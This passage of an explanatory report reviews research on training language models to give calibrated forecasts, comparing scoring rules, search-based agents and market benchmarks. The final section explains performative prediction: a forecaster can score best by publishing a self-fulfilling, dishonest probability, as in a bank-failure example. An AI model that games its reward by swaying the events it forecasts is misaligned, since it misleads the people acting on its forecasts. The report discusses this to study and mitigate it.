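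In the second, they trained Qwen3-4B on real biology experiments to predict whether turning down one gene would strongly affect a given pattern of gene activity.

| Experiment | ECE, with division → without | AUROC, with division → without | Accuracy, with division → without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 0.239 → 0.002 | 0.75 → 0.82 | 75% → 75% |
| Gene experiments | 0.292 → 0.036 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 67% → 68% |

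Accuracy, the share of outcomes on the side of 50% that the model favored, hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would miss the problem. AUROC was lower with the division, partly because giving only extreme probabilities produces many ties. PPO, which doesn't use this division, was about as well calibrated as GRPO without it.

In the gene experiment, the reward on validation questions began to fall early in the standard GRPO run, but Bereket and Leskovec let the run continue to see how it would end. A developer who stopped training when that reward peaked would presumably have gotten a less overconfident model.

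Turtel and colleagues' experiments on news events support the same conclusion. With standard GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 8% without the division. However, the model trained without the division sometimes mixed Chinese into its English or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both.

Ye and colleagues tested the division on a larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, with questions that often had several possible outcomes. They reported Brier scores on the older scale, from 0 to 2. With the log score as the reward, training with the division worsened the model's Brier score from 0.731 to 0.779, while training without it improved the score to 0.687. The division mainly harmed calibration, and discrimination and accuracy changed little.

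### Which proper score works best?

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared five proper scores as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The team included Tetlock, who helped lead the Good Judgment Project. They trained the model without the division on 7,076 questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. For each question, the model received summaries of articles published before the forecast date.

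The spherical score is another standard proper scoring rule. Of the two beta scores, Beta(2,8) concentrates its penalties on low probabilities and Beta(8,8) on probabilities near 50%.

| Reward | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
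| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

Every reward improved the Brier score, and the first four cut ECE by about half or more. The differences among these four are too small to show which is best, because most of the figures come from a single training run. In repeats of the log and Brier runs with three random seeds, the small differences in overall performance varied with the seed.

Beta(8,8) was clearly worse for calibration. Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the true probabilities were probably low. Although this rule is strictly proper, its weight at 10% is less than a thousandth of its weight at 50%, so a model trained with it can learn almost nothing about low probabilities.

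Giving up is again a problem when the model has to name the outcome itself, as in "Who will win the election?" *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a model, OpenForecaster, on about 50,000 such questions. The model learned little about hard questions from a reward like RLCR's, which gives little extra credit for right answers at low confidence. Adding another point for a right answer improved accuracy without worsening the Brier score, and the model answered "Unknown" in only about 4% of samples.

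### Reducing the noise in outcomes

In *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026) studied noisy outcomes by training models to predict a team's chance of winning an American football game already in progress. Rewarding the model according to each game's actual result failed, and training damaged its written reasoning.

The researchers instead rewarded the model for giving probabilities that matched how often teams in similar situations had won in the past. They also kept the reward from changing the model's reasoning, either by having it answer directly or by excluding the reasoning from the update. A model with 7 billion weights that answered directly then became as well calibrated as the betting market. This method needs many similar past cases, which are available for football but not for most political events.

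Market prices are another less noisy target. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) trained small models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights to match Polymarket prices. They all improved and then leveled off at about the same point. Because the reward is for matching the price, a model trained this way also learns to copy the market's mistakes and isn't rewarded for forecasting better than the market.

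### Learning to search as well as to forecast

Later projects also train models to find their own evidence. Ye and colleagues let GLM-4.5-Air search a dated news archive, read articles and run calculations. They asked the model to forecast each of 1,028 Polymarket events on several dates before the outcome and rewarded every forecast with its negative Brier score.

On new events, training improved the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626 and accuracy from 42% to 51%. A version trained on each event at only one date scored 0.668, so repeating questions as the news changed helped, most of all for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead. Training also improved the Brier score on FutureX, a separate set of forecasting questions, from 0.612 to 0.528.

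Most of the gain from training came from turning evidence into better probabilities. Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, then had both models forecast from each collection. With the same articles, the trained model's Brier score was about 0.06 better than the untrained model's. The trained model's articles improved scores by only 0.011 to 0.016, though they also helped two models from other companies.

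Training on articles chosen in advance may teach a model to do less research. When Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with OpenForecaster's method and then let it search, it used tools about 8 times per forecast, compared with 12 before this training.

Afifi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-35B on 2,113 Polymarket questions with live web search and a Brier reward. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and it gave forecasts on nearly 100% of questions, up from 79%. Its Brier score was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5 using the same tools.

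The two models practically tied, and both did worse than a constant forecast of 50%, which scores 0.25. The questions were deliberately hard, since the set included only those with market prices between 10% and 90%. But the market prices scored 0.189 on the same questions, so better forecasts were possible.

### Comparison with human forecasters

Betting markets are the most common human benchmark in this research, and models without access to market prices usually do worse than the market. On Ye and colleagues' questions, the crowd assigned the actual outcome, on average, about twice the probability that the untrained model did and about 1.5 times the probability that the trained model did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was only slightly closer to the crowd than the trained model was.

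These tests put the models at a disadvantage. Ye and colleagues limited them to archived news, and Afifi and colleagues allowed them only three searches and filtered the results, while traders had no such limits. When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, the models' Brier scores moved close to the crowd's, but no model reliably beat the crowd.

Direct comparisons with individual forecasters are harder to find and go out of date quickly. *ForecastBench* (2024) gave people and models the same questions. The median forecast of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a Brier score of 0.076, compared with 0.096 for the median forecast of members of the public and 0.130 for the best model, GPT-4o. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

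The benchmark's questions change every two weeks, so its more recent scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a score of 0.176 for a trained agent called DeepForecaster-GRPO, but this doesn't show that the agent is worse than GPT-4o was in 2024. On 126 Polymarket questions from late August and early September 2026, the agent scored 0.160, which was worse than the market.

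The models come closer to people in calibration than in overall accuracy. In Turtel and colleagues' tests, the market's ECE was 0.043 and the best trained model's was 0.054. These figures can't be compared directly with the 2 or 3 points of overconfidence in the Good Judgment tournaments, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out in average overconfidence but not in ECE.

Nobody has shown how well these gains persist when the forecasts have consequences. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that OpenForecaster has not been tested with real money or in expert tournaments. Turtel and colleagues' trading profits were hypothetical.

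### Forecasts that change the outcome

All these training methods assume that the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Incentivizing Honest Performative Predictions with Proper Scoring Rules* (2023). They call a forecast honest if it matches the event's probability after people have heard the forecast, and show that the forecast with the best expected score is generally not honest.

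Suppose a model publishes the chance q that a bank will fail, and worried customers withdraw their money if the number is high. Let the actual chance of failure be 20% plus 0.6 times the published number:

| Published chance | Actual chance | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

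The only honest forecast is 50%, but it has the worst expected Brier score. Announcing that the bank will certainly fail makes failure more likely and therefore easier to predict. Announcing that the bank is safe does far less harm but scores equally well.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that if there are only two outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a different scoring rule can make the best forecast as close to honest as desired. No scoring rule can do this with three or more outcomes. They also considered forecasters that treat the outcome's probability as fixed when choosing a report. Such a forecaster would settle on 50% in the bank example, because from any other number it would move its report toward the actual chance.

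When a model trains on past events, its forecasts can't change the outcomes. Ye and colleagues state this condition in their proof that the reward favors honest forecasts. The condition may not hold when a model trains on events that are still undecided, especially if people act on its forecasts or it can take actions of its own. A developer could reduce the risk by rewarding only forecasts that nobody sees before the outcome, and by giving the model no tools that could affect the event.
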